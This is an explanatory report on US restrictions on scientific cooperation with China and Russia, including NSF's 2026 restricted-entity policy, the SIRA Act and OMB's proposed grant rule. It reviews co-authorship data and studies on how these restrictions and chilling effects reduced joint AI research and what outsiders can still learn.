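# How Restricting Scientific Cooperation Between the United States, China and Russia Affects the Transparency of AI Research

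## What the restrictions are and what they were meant to do

Scientific cooperation between the United States and China grew for about four decades after the two countries opened diplomatic relations in 1979. Both governments have been cutting it back since about 2018. Western governments broke off most official scientific ties with Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Artificial intelligence (AI) is among the fields most affected, because all three governments treat it as a military technology as well as a commercial one.

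Critics say the restrictions leave each country knowing less about what the others are doing in AI, and make researchers who lose their foreign partners more likely to take up military projects. Either effect could occur without the other. Defenders of the restrictions say that cooperation itself helps military programmes.

Scientific cooperation includes agreements between governments, but researchers also write papers together, share grants, visit each other's laboratories, train each other's students and meet at conferences. Scholars usually measure cooperation by co-authorship, meaning papers with authors from two countries, because papers are easy to count. This measure leaves out a lot, particularly tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people share when they work side by side.

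Visibility is what people outside a country can learn about its AI research from any source. Transparency is narrower, covering only what researchers, companies and governments disclose themselves. A laboratory that publishes nothing has little or no transparency, but foreigners may still know a fair amount about it from a former student or from testing its products. A restriction on cooperation can therefore lower visibility even if every laboratory keeps disclosing what it did before.

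Much AI research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Software that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car can, with some changes, detect vehicles for a drone. The Chinese government also has a policy, called military-civil fusion, of drawing civilian universities and companies into military development. This policy makes it hard for American officials to treat any Chinese partner as purely civilian, and much of their rule-making responds to that difficulty.

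### From the Wolf Amendment to the restricted-party lists

The oldest of the current American rules is about space. In 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using appropriated money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally" with China or any Chinese-owned company, unless a statute specifically allowed it. The rule is called the Wolf Amendment, after the Virginia congressman Frank Wolf. It is a rider, a condition attached to a spending law, and Congress has renewed it in later spending laws, as the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) recounts.

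The Wolf Amendment restricts NASA's spending on bilateral work with China. It does not ban contact between scientists, and Americans and Chinese can still meet in projects that include other countries. Few AI researchers depend on NASA funding, so the direct effect on AI was probably small. But the amendment became a model for later rules, and one of the 2026 measures is an explicit attempt to extend it to the whole government.

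Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative at the Department of Justice in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Its targets included university researchers whom China might be using to transfer technology. The Initiative created no new offence, and working with Chinese colleagues stayed legal. In the academic cases, prosecutors mostly charged people with hiding Chinese positions or income from their universities, grant agencies or the tax authorities. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber on such charges in December 2021. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest.

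The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who announced the decision, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one country's name had fed a perception of bias. For research transparency, that perception matters at least as much as the verdicts, because a scientist who has watched a colleague's arrest may, out of fear, give up contacts that no law forbids. This is known as a chilling effect.

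Meanwhile, the government was expanding its restricted-party lists, which name foreign organisations with which the United States limits trade, funding or joint work. The best known is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which dates from 1997. An American exporter needs a licence to send a listed organisation any goods, software or technology that the list's rules cover. Commerce has added Chinese universities with close ties to the armed forces, including the Harbin Institute of Technology (2020), and AI companies such as SenseTime (2019) and Zhipu (2025). The Department of Defense keeps one list of Chinese military companies and another of universities and other bodies that it links to military-civil fusion.

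Until recently, an institution's presence on one of these lists did not generally stop an American scientist from writing a paper with someone who worked there. American export rules do not cover published research, and requiring a licence for equipment does not prohibit scientists from talking to each other. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reminds its researchers that the lists rest on different laws, serve different purposes and carry different legal restrictions, and that the agencies which fund research may use them to build further restrictions of their own. In 2026 the agencies began doing so in earnest, using lists drawn up for export controls, sanctions and investment restrictions to determine whom funded scientists may not do research with.

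### The National Science Foundation's letter

The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, was the first to act, issuing rules on research collaboration early in 2026. The National Science Foundation (NSF) followed on 8 July with letter NSF 26-022 to the research community. The letter is the most important measure for academic AI because NSF has long supplied most of the federal money for basic computer science at American universities. It has little effect on the companies that build the leading AI systems, because they do not depend on NSF grants.

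*New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Steptoe, describes the policy's terms. Organisations may not receive NSF money for research in collaboration with a restricted entity or its employees. The senior and key personnel on an award, roughly the lead scientists named in the proposal, may not collaborate with such an entity on the funded research, hold a position there, or receive research support from it.

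When a university submits a proposal, each of the senior and key personnel must certify compliance, and so must the authorised organisational representative, the administrator with the power to commit the university to the project. For false certifications, Steptoe points to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover damages and penalties from anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim for federal money. Steptoe is a law firm that sells compliance advice, so it has some reason to dwell on the danger, but the sums involved do give universities reason to be careful. NSF is the second-largest federal funder of the University of Kentucky, at $37.3 million in fiscal year 2026, according to the university's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026).

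The letter's Appendix A contains 12 lists, according to Ohio State's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. UCSF arranges the same appendix under seven agency headings, including the Departments of War, Commerce, Treasury and State, so a figure of seven probably refers to agencies rather than lists.

It is harder to say how much of Chinese science the 12 lists cover. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, says they name many Chinese companies and "some Chinese universities". A report in the journal *Science*, excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, says the ban reaches nearly all Chinese research institutions and the lists name hundreds of leading universities, national laboratories and other bodies. These descriptions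 can be reconciled. China has some three thousand institutions of higher education, so a few hundred names are a small share, but research is concentrated in the leading institutions, which are also the most likely partners for an American AI group.

The letter also changes how NSF screens projects. Under the new policy, the only test is whether the partner is on a list. Under TRUST, a framework NSF introduced in 2024, staff were to weigh the risks of a sensitive project and look for ways to reduce them. From December 2025, according to NSF's *Policies and Procedures*, lead investigators also had to certify each year that they belonged to no malign foreign talent recruitment programme, the official term for schemes through which certain foreign governments reward scientists for passing on knowledge or taking undisclosed posts. Under those earlier rules, a low-risk project with a listed university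 could still go ahead.

NSF gave no exact start date but said it intended to apply the ban in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, alongside new general guidance on its grants. The University of South Alabama's *Research Security* tells the university's researchers that NSF has begun to incorporate the restrictions ahead of full implementation.

### What a funded AI researcher may and may not do

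A professor at an American university might have an NSF grant to make language models more reliable and a longtime co-author at the Harbin Institute of Technology.

Once the policy applies to her grant, she may not work with him on the research that NSF pays for. She also may not hold a visiting post at Harbin or take research money from it while the award runs. According to the list of prohibitions in the University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities*, the bans on posts and support apply to the researcher herself, so she may not hold a post at Harbin even if it has nothing to do with language models.

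She may still read and cite Harbin's papers. Nothing in the published summaries of the policy stops her from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available for anyone to run and test. She may also work with a Chinese university that is on none of the lists. If her colleague leaves Harbin for such a university, the NSF policy no longer prevents them from working together, even though his knowledge hasn't changed.

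It seems she is also allowed to keep working with him at Harbin on a project that NSF does not fund, because the ban on collaboration applies to research under the award. In practice, the two projects will be hard to keep separate. Her doctoral students draw their stipends from the grant, the grant paid for some of her computers, and an idea from the unfunded project may turn up in the funded one. Her university has to decide whether it can certify that the two are separate, and it faces penalties only if it certifies too readily.

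The largest gap is that NSF has not defined "collaboration." Suppose the professor finishes the funded work alone and then writes a survey article with her colleague that discusses the results. Or suppose she is one of forty authors on a paper that introduces a new test for language models, and another of the forty works for a listed company. Co-authorship alone may or may not count as collaboration in these cases. Steptoe advises universities to treat joint publications, visiting scholars, shared data and projects with many institutions as possibly covered by the ban. It is also unclear whether the ban will apply to existing grants or to buying a standard research tool from a listed company.

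These gaps affect research even while they remain open. Steptoe recommends that universities stop letting professors prepare NSF applications on their own and instead send the applications through a central office that screens every partner. Such an office has nothing to gain from approving a doubtful paper, so some permitted work will probably stop too.

### The SIRA Act

A bill before Congress would settle the question of co-authorship. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act, on 14 May. John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' bill of the same name (2026) five days later.

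The House bill would apply to research money from every federal agency. It defines research collaboration as "any activity conducted as part of a federally funded research award," with examples including co-authorship, sharing data or software, joint laboratories, visiting scholars and the joint supervision of students. The professor's paper with her Harbin colleague would therefore count if it came out of her award. A paper produced without federal money would seem to fall outside the definition.

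The bill names 14 lists and lets the President and three cabinet secretaries add others. Some of the 14 have little to do with weapons, such as one on forced labour in Xinjiang and another on biotechnology companies. The bill also covers any individual "associated with" a listed entity, whereas NSF refers to employees. The bill does not define the term, so a doctoral student at Harbin might well be covered.

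The head of an agency could waive the ban case by case if national security requires it, or if the collaboration is essential to a clearly defined scientific, public health or security purpose that the parties could not reasonably achieve without it. The agency would then have 30 days to tell Congress who received the waiver and why. That is a demanding standard for routine academic work, and many agency heads seem unlikely to sign such a notice for a paper on language models. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it, alone or as part of a larger law, before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

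### The proposed grant rule

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes the general rules for federal grants, made the broadest proposal on 29 May 2026. Most of the draft deals with other matters, such as diversity programmes and the power of political appointees to review and end grants. Section 200.220 would bar recipients of federal assistance from spending it on collaborations, agreements or activities with "covered foreign countries" or covered foreign entities.

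OMB presents the proposed rule as an extension of the Wolf Amendment, which covers only a handful of agencies. The rule would cover all federal assistance and, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), would also reach countries other than China. The Wolf Amendment restricts only work done "bilaterally", which leaves room for cooperation through larger international projects. OMB's wording, "bilateral or multilateral", would close that route. The ban would also cover travel and the share of a university's overheads that supports such work. Most importantly for the professor, a ban on a whole country would apply whether or not her partner's university is on a list.

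The draft allows exceptions where a statute authorises the work, or where the head of the agency finds that it poses no risk to national security and serves the national interest. Recipients could still use money from other sources to collaborate. AIP notes that the draft would also bar recipients from spending grant money on publishing costs. That rule would apply with or without a foreign partner, and it affects transparency more directly than anything else in the proposal.

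OMB wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, but it drew almost 500,000 public comments and Congress paused it. Negotiators agreed to the pause at the start of August as part of a temporary spending deal, as Fischler reported in *Funding deal could spare agencies another shutdown fight* (2026). President Trump signed the deal on 2 September. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) explains that section 157 of the law bars OMB from issuing the rule, or any substantially similar one, through 11 December.

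As of 8 December 2026, the rule was not in force and the block on it had three days left. That day, the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee from both parties introduced a bill to extend the block to 19 March 2027, according to *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (Smith, 2026). The Senate was preparing a different and much larger bill. If the block lapses, OMB may finish its work, but a final rule generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, according to *The Year-End Pile-Up* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. The earliest likely date is therefore the second week of January. The delay does not affect NSF's separately announced policy on restricted entities.

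### The purposes their authors give

OMB says section 200.220 is meant "to protect the national security interests of the United States" and to apply existing statutory restrictions consistently. It argues that Congress has already found a risk for some agencies, and that a single standard would reduce the same risk for the rest. OMB also says repeatedly that the rule as a whole will improve transparency, by which it means transparency about how grantees spend public money. This is unrelated to how much anyone discloses about AI.

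NSF likewise cited national security and foreign policy, and called its existing safeguards "not sufficient". It also gave an administrative reason, which was that a researcher with grants from both NSF and the Department of Defense would have one set of rules to follow.

In *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China about the NSF letter, Moolenaar said that federal taxpayer money should not support work with Chinese entities that are "national security risks or human rights abusers". His committee had spent two years publishing reports on federally funded projects with listed organisations, some of which it connected to China's military modernisation. The committee complained that most American research universities had declined to adopt such a ban voluntarily.

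All of these purposes concern what China might gain. The two broader proposals address what the United States might learn from joint work only through their exceptions, under which an agency head may decide that a particular collaboration serves the national interest or an essential scientific purpose. Steptoe and Ohio State mention no such exception in their accounts of the NSF policy.

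## How far US-China AI collaboration has fallen, and how much the restrictions caused

American and Chinese scientists wrote about 55,000 papers together in 2017 and about 45,000 in 2022, a fall of 18%. These counts, cited in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025), come from NSF statistics that cover all fields of science. A separate database from the company Clarivate shows a drop of nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024. Before the decline, joint papers had grown at double-digit annual rates since 2005.

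American researchers did not cut back on foreign collaboration in general. Between 2017 and 2024, their joint papers with colleagues in the European Union grew by 21%, and those with Indian colleagues nearly doubled.

The date of the decline is less certain than its size. Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023), a news report on the same edition of NSF's statistics, dates the first decline in decades to 2020. Analysts for the Japanese government found the first drop, of 5%, in 2021, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. The date helps identify the cause. If joint papers began to fall right after 2017, the China Initiative cannot have started the decline, because it began only in late 2018 and most papers take a year or more to appear. A decline starting in 2020 or 2021 fits the restrictions better, but the pandemic could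 also explain it. It seems safe to say that joint output in the early 2020s was well below its earlier peak, but 2017 seems too uncertain a starting date to base an argument on.

### Joint papers in AI

It is not clear that the number of joint AI papers has fallen. ETO counted about 3% more of them in 2021 than in 2020, although joint papers across all fields fell by 5% that year. Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the yearly AI Index, reported 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021, five times the number in 2010. Feng pointed out in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* that the figure had been above 10,000 the year before. But according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the next edition of the AI Index showed joint papers growing by 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the smallest rise since 2010. The two editions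 differ on whether the number rose or fell that year, possibly because databases go on adding papers long after publication, but either way growth had more or less stopped.

Counts of joint US-China AI papers differ far more in their totals than in their trends. The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) gives 13,631 joint articles for the twenty years to 2022. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), using ETO's data, gives more than 46,000 for a single decade. The Board relied on a subject category in the Scopus database, while ETO evidently includes a much broader range of papers. Change over time therefore cannot be measured by comparing an earlier figure from one count with a later figure from the other. In both counts, the United States and China write more AI papers together than any other pair of countries.

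Evidence for the years since 2021 is thin. WIRED magazine used an AI coding tool to sort the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It found that 141 of 5,290 papers in 2025 had authors from both American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024 (Knight, *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*). The number of joint papers rose while their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, so the same data could be reported as growth or decline. Two years of data from one conference prove little either way.

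*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025), published in The Strategist, reports that joint US-China research in 74 "critical technologies" peaked in 2019 and has fallen since. It was written by analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that has warned universities about Chinese military partners since 2018. This is the clearest evidence of a peak in research close to AI, but it combines all 74 technologies, so it doesn't show whether or when collaboration in AI itself peaked. Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in these technologies in 2016 and now take part in slightly more than a quarter.

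Simon and Wagner report one steep fall within AI, a 54% drop over ten years in joint papers on "advanced neural network applications". But that topic label is narrow, and joint papers on "topic modeling", an older way of sorting texts by subject, fell almost as much. Researchers everywhere may have moved on to newer methods. Without the worldwide trend for the same label, the drop doesn't show that Americans and Chinese stopped working together on neural networks.

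### Why the peaks fall in different years

The share of China's AI papers with a co-author in another country rose from 7% in 2009 to 23% in 2015, then fell to 16% in 2022, according to Boothby and Schneider's NSF brief, *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*. The share peaked three years before the China Initiative began, though the number of such papers can keep growing for years after their share peaks. The share of US AI papers with a foreign co-author rose from 24% to 39% over the two decades to 2022.

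China published 42,524 AI papers in 2022 and the United States 12,642, so the same joint papers make up a share of American output more than three times as large as their share of Chinese output. When China's domestic research grows quickly, the share of its papers with foreign co-authors falls even if every existing partnership continues.

ASPI's analysts allow for the growth of both countries with a measure they call collaboration intensity:

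I = C / √(R₁ × R₂)

Here C is the two countries' joint output, with less weight for papers that also have authors from elsewhere, and R₁ and R₂ are the countries' total outputs. If each country publishes 1,000 papers and they write 100 together, √(R₁R₂) is 1,000 and the intensity is 10%. If China's output then grows to 4,000 and nothing else changes, the square root becomes 2,000 and the intensity halves to 5%, even though the two countries still write 100 papers together. By this measure, US-China work in critical technologies is falling back toward its 2005 level. Part of the decline is withdrawal, since the number of joint papers also fell, and part is due to the growth in China's total output.

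Li and colleagues found that international collaboration in AI also peaked early. They studied 106,622 papers from 13 top conferences between 2000 and 2024 and measured the fraction of co-author pairs that spanned two countries. In most subfields that fraction was highest in 2010–2014. In machine learning it had fallen to 5% by 2020–2024. In those last five years, US-China work made up about 12.4% of international collaboration at these conferences, but only about 8% in machine learning. Li and colleagues suspect that worsening relations are responsible, though they call this speculation. In most subfields the decline had begun by 2015, so its first years need some other explanation.

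Papers also appear well after collaborations begin. A biology paper published in 2022 may stem from a 2017 grant application. Simon and Wagner call co-authorship a "lagging indicator" for this reason and expect it to fall further. AI researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences and often post drafts within months, so a drop in collaboration should show up sooner in AI than in biology. Even so, none of these figures can reflect NSF's July 2026 letter, and its effect may not show up until papers published in 2028.

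### Which way other countries have moved

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to find which pairs of countries work together more than their size would predict. For each year, they built randomised networks in which every country kept roughly its real number of collaborations and of partner countries, but its partners were chosen at random. They then measured how many standard deviations the real number of joint papers for each pair lay above or below the random average.

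Researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together over time, but since 2000 the number has fallen further and further below what would be expected by chance. The same is true of how often they cite each other. This trend was already under way in the 2000s, so rules from 2018 cannot have started it, though they may have sped it up.

Among other large producers of AI research, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. A larger group, including Australia, Brazil, Russia and Spain, moved towards China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States. This is striking for South Korea and Taiwan, which depend heavily on American military support. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved towards both the United States and China.

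Gallo and colleagues measure the direction of change over two decades, so their list does not sort countries into two camps. A country can move away from a partner with which it still works a great deal. India still writes more papers with Americans than chance predicts. Britain is listed as moving away from China, yet 21% of all British AI papers in 2021 had Chinese co-authors, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Some placements are also uncertain, because elsewhere the same paper lists Australia and Spain among the countries that drew closer to both the United States and China. The American network remains wider, with stronger-than-chance ties to 46 countries in 2017–2021, compared with 17 for China.

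The pattern outside AI is similar. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, a 2026 study of all science, finds that other countries generally preferred American partners to Chinese ones until about 2010, after which the preference gradually reversed. In critical technologies, ASPI's analysts find that Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to 8th among China's most intensive partners between 2005 and 2024, and Iran from 35th to 25th. A Chinese researcher who loses an American co-author thus has more places to look for a replacement than in 2005.

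### Comparing researchers with and without the lost partners

Chinese science was changing so fast in these years that a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of the restrictions' effect. Economists try to account for this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

In an invented example, American laboratories with Chinese partners publish 10 papers a year before 2018 and 11 a year afterwards, while laboratories with partners in other foreign countries go from 8 to 10. Without the restrictions, the laboratories with Chinese partners would presumably have gained two papers as well and reached 12. The estimated effect of the restrictions is therefore a loss of one paper a year, or about 8%, even though these laboratories published more than before.

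This comparison isolates the effect of the restrictions only if two assumptions hold. The two groups must have been following parallel trends beforehand, which a researcher can check. It is harder to check that nothing else affected only one group afterwards. China's long border closure during the pandemic, for instance, would have hurt the laboratories with Chinese partners most. The method can also exaggerate the effect if laboratories with other partners take over projects that those with Chinese partners abandon, because one group then gains while the other loses.

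*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) made almost exactly this comparison in the life sciences. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and investigations of individual scientists followed. Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 lead scientists in the United States who had co-authored papers with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had co-authored only with people in other foreign countries. They followed both groups from 2015 to 2021.

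After 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners published 2.1% fewer papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, than the comparison group's record implied they would. Citations to those papers, which indicate how much other scientists used the work, fell much more, by 10.1%. The two groups had followed similar trends until 2018, and the gap had appeared by 2019, before the pandemic.

This is good evidence that the investigations hurt American biologists, but weak evidence about AI. The losses were larger in fields with more NIH money and in fields with more US-China work, and AI has plenty of US-China work but little NIH money. The study also measured the scientists' productivity, and we can't tell from a 10% fall in citations how many partnerships ended.

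*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) used Scopus papers from all fields to compare Chinese researchers who had worked heavily with Americans and never with Europeans to those who had worked heavily with Europeans and never with Americans. After 2018, papers with American co-authors fell markedly relative to papers with European co-authors. The researchers who had relied on Americans did not find equally good replacements. Their total number of papers dropped only slightly, but their citations fell by 6% and their papers in the top 5% of journals fell by about 9%.

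The harm was greatest for the strongest Chinese researchers, for those in fields that Americans dominated, and for those whose American co-authors had played a leading part. AI was one such American-dominated field in 2018. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2023) that American-based researchers led 44% of the most-cited 1% of AI papers in the preceding years, and Chinese-based researchers 11%. The effect on Chinese AI researchers may therefore have been larger than average. But Aghion and colleagues give no separate estimate for AI in their main results, and top journals are a poor measure of AI research because the best work mostly appears at conferences.

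Aghion and colleagues also estimate that, without the China Initiative, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 60,000. This national estimate warrants more caution, because it appears to attribute the entire observed fall in US-Chinese papers to American policy, and how much of that fall the policy caused is in dispute. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and acknowledge that Li and Wang (2024), using a similar design, found a considerably smaller effect on the researchers themselves.

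Restrictions can also reduce collaboration before it starts, by keeping future co-authors from meeting. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon et al., 2024) used CVs that scientists post online, including those of 129,223 people who began STEM doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, students with Chinese names became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme. Those who did come were 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead.

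Flynn and colleagues do not report a figure for AI, but fewer students probably means fewer joint AI papers. AlShebli and colleagues compared AI researchers in China who had moved there from the United States with similar researchers who had not. US-based co-authors appeared in about 54% of the movers' collaborations and under 3% of the others'. For researchers who had moved from China to the United States, the corresponding figures for Chinese co-authors were 42% and 1.5%. People who move tend to have friends and former supervisors in the other country, so moving may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is so large that a 15% drop in student arrivals could plausibly prevent more joint work over a career than many of the formal rules do.

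After 2016, scientists in China cited American research less, especially recent and leading work, while American citations of Chinese research stayed the same on average. But Americans had little knowledge of Chinese science to lose. The 2026 study of geographical biases finds that American scientists show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work.

### Formal rules or fear

Flynn and colleagues argue that most of what they measured was a chilling effect. Many of the changes began around 2016, before the most concrete policies existed. The changes also affected ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people who were probably Chinese-American, two groups unlikely to face enforcement action. Chinese applications and enrolments fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states, although visa law is the same in every state. Earlier research had found no rise in visa refusals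 that could explain the fall in Chinese students.

If the decline began in 2016, the formal restrictions caused only part of it, and campaign speeches and public hostility also contributed. Flynn and colleagues measure the combined effect of policy, rhetoric and public opinion, so they cannot estimate how much each contributed. They also infer ethnicity from names, which is bound to misclassify some people.

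Fear of the NIH investigations seems to have affected many more scientists than the investigations themselves. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists. Even if all of them had been among the 35,140 scientists with Chinese partners in Jia and colleagues' study, they would have made up only 0.6% of the group, far too few to account for most of a 10% fall in citations. Several of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed said they were now less willing to start projects with people in China and had changed their research topics as a result. Others described losing NIH money or access to Chinese students.

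In a larger survey, cited by Aghion and colleagues, Lee and Li questioned 1,949 researchers at top American universities in 2021. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, given by 61% of that group, was a wish to keep their distance from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative. Roughly one in ten researchers with recent China-related work therefore ended or suspended a collaboration for this reason, not counting those who decided against starting one.

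All of this evidence comes from universities, where scientists depend on federal grants and must disclose their foreign ties. Much of the leading AI research now takes place in companies, whose researchers have other reasons to avoid Chinese co-authors, especially trade secrecy. No one seems to have measured whether the investigations frightened them too.

### Growth at home

The main rival explanation for the decline is that China needs foreign partners less than it used to. China produced 31% of the world's 3.5 million scientific papers in 2024 and the United States 12%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026). A machine-learning researcher in Beijing may now be able to find a good co-author at their own institution.

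*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) makes the fullest case that American rules did not drive the decline in collaboration. Its author, Caroline Wagner, also co-wrote the report with the 55,000 and 45,000 figures. She shows that the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell between 2018 and 2022 in every field she could analyse, by amounts ranging from under 3 percentage points in engineering to 17 in psychology. The fall was smallest in sensitive fields, where she reasons it should have been largest if American rules were the cause. Computer science, which includes AI, lost between 3 and 6 points, while subjects with little relevance to security, such as nursing and dentistry, fell steeply.

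By Wagner's counts, China's output rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. She calls this a 54% increase, but it is 117%; 54% is the increase as a share of the 2025 total. Purely domestic papers rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million. Subtracting these from the totals gives the number of papers with foreign co-authors, which rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, or about 7% a year. Their share of China's output fell because domestic papers grew faster.

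The growth of research within China does not directly explain the fall in joint papers with Americans. Growth at home can shrink the American share even if every partnership continues, but the number of US-China papers also fell. Domestic growth could have contributed indirectly if Chinese researchers who found good partners at home stopped looking abroad, but then their work with Europeans should have declined too. Aghion and colleagues find that the European share of co-authors on Chinese papers has risen continuously since 2005, while the American share rose until 2018 and then dropped sharply. The pandemic is a poor explanation for the same reason, since it closed China's borders to Europeans too.

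Wagner's comparison of fields has a related weakness, because her shares count all foreign partners together. If a computer scientist in Shanghai replaces an American co-author with a British one, the figure does not change. A field's share also falls fastest where domestic research grows fastest, which Wagner thinks happened in psychology and the health professions. The differences between fields may therefore reflect the growth of Chinese research more than the deterrent effect of the restrictions. Wagner writes that her design cannot attribute any change to any policy, and that her data cannot show partnerships that never formed because of fear.

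Wagner also looked for signs of caution in the wording of computer science abstracts, using samples from 2014–2017 and 2019–2023. In papers with a Chinese affiliation, "facial recognition" disappeared and "surveillance" became 45% less frequent, while "surveillance" grew more common worldwide. Wagner suggests that authors were avoiding sensitive words. But "face recognition", which means the same thing as "facial recognition", declined about as much in the Chinese papers (31%) as worldwide (32%). "Drone" became seven times as frequent in the Chinese papers, though authors avoiding sensitive words would probably have avoided it too. The samples are small and Wagner calls the result preliminary, so it is best to treat it as a hint.

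The share of China's papers with foreign coauthors fell mostly because researchers in China published more papers without them. The same is probably true in AI, where the share began to fall in 2015. Across all fields, the restrictions and the hostility around them are the most likely cause of much of the fall in the number of papers written with Americans. In AI, that number had stopped growing by 2021 but had not fallen. It would be much higher today if the earlier growth had continued, but no study has estimated how much of the shortfall the restrictions caused.

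### What the joint AI papers were worth

Those missing papers would probably have been better than average. AlShebli and colleagues analysed more than five million AI papers and compared joint US-China papers with others published in the same year, by teams of the same size, whose last author (usually the head of the laboratory) was at the same institution. Chinese-led papers with an American co-author received more citations in their first two years than their matches throughout 2005–2018. American-led papers gained from a Chinese co-author only in the last four of those years, when the gain was about as large as for Chinese-led papers.

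Collaborating across twelve time zones may be so tiresome that only promising projects survive, which could explain the advantage of US-China papers. AlShebli and colleagues tested this with collaborations between Canada and South Korea, which are about as far apart on the clock, and found no such advantage. Their test doesn't rule out the possibility that the best American and Chinese researchers seek each other out, and matching on the last author's institution only partly corrects for this. Jia and colleagues and Aghion and colleagues followed the same people before and after 2018 and found that citations fell once collaboration became harder. Their results come from outside AI, but they suggest that some of the benefit of collaboration is real.

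If so, the timing was unlucky for the United States. The Chinese side gained more from working together for most of the period, and the restrictions came just after the benefits had evened out.

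## What joint work reveals, and what outsiders can see without it

Anyone can read a joint paper, but its authors know much more than they put in it. The professor whose co-author is at Harbin can still read his papers, but on her NSF project she can no longer ask him which of his experiments failed or who has shown interest in the ones that worked.

How much an outsider loses without joint work depends on what they want to know. They may want to know about capabilities (what another country's AI systems can do), methods (how the developers made them), customers (who the work is for, including the armed forces) or plans (what the developers mean to do next). Most sources are good for one or two of these and poor for the rest.

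| Source | What it mainly reveals | Does a ban on joint projects cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Methods, some capabilities | No |
| Released code and weights | Capabilities, part of the methods | No |
| Paid access to a model | Capabilities | No |
| Conversation between partners | Methods, including failures; sometimes plans | Largely |
| People who move | Methods, customers and plans, up to the day they left | Not directly |
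| Laboratory visits | Staff and equipment, sometimes customers | Largely |
| Patents | Methods, after a long delay | No |
| Procurement notices and official plans | Customers and plans | No |

### What partners learn from each other

Papers are the best public guide to methods, but they are selective. Authors publish what worked, and few name a military customer. Research partners hear of results before readers do, though only slightly before in AI, where drafts appear quickly. Language is less of an obstacle in AI than in other sciences. Simon and Wagner point out that Chinese scientists increasingly publish in domestic journals, most of which are in Chinese. AI researchers still compete for places at the big international conferences, which use English.

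Sometimes scientists can't repeat a result from the published paper alone and need to work with the people who produced it. The sociologist Harry Collins described such a case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Around 1980, physicists in Moscow measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion, and they reported far longer times than anyone else could get. Western laboratories had the papers, but for some twenty years none could repeat the result. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after its members had spent time in the lab with the Moscow team. Among other things, they learned how to grease the thread that held the crystal, which a Moscow physicist did by running the thread over his nose.

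AI is only partly like the sapphire case. A model's weights are a file, and a copy works exactly like the original, so researchers can run a model without visiting the lab that made it. Training a large model is closer to the sapphire case, because developers have to decide how to mix their data, what to do when a run goes wrong halfway through, and which published ideas to ignore because they fail at scale. A ban on joint projects cuts off knowledge of how to make these decisions, but only where the partner has it, and most university groups in either country do not train the largest models.

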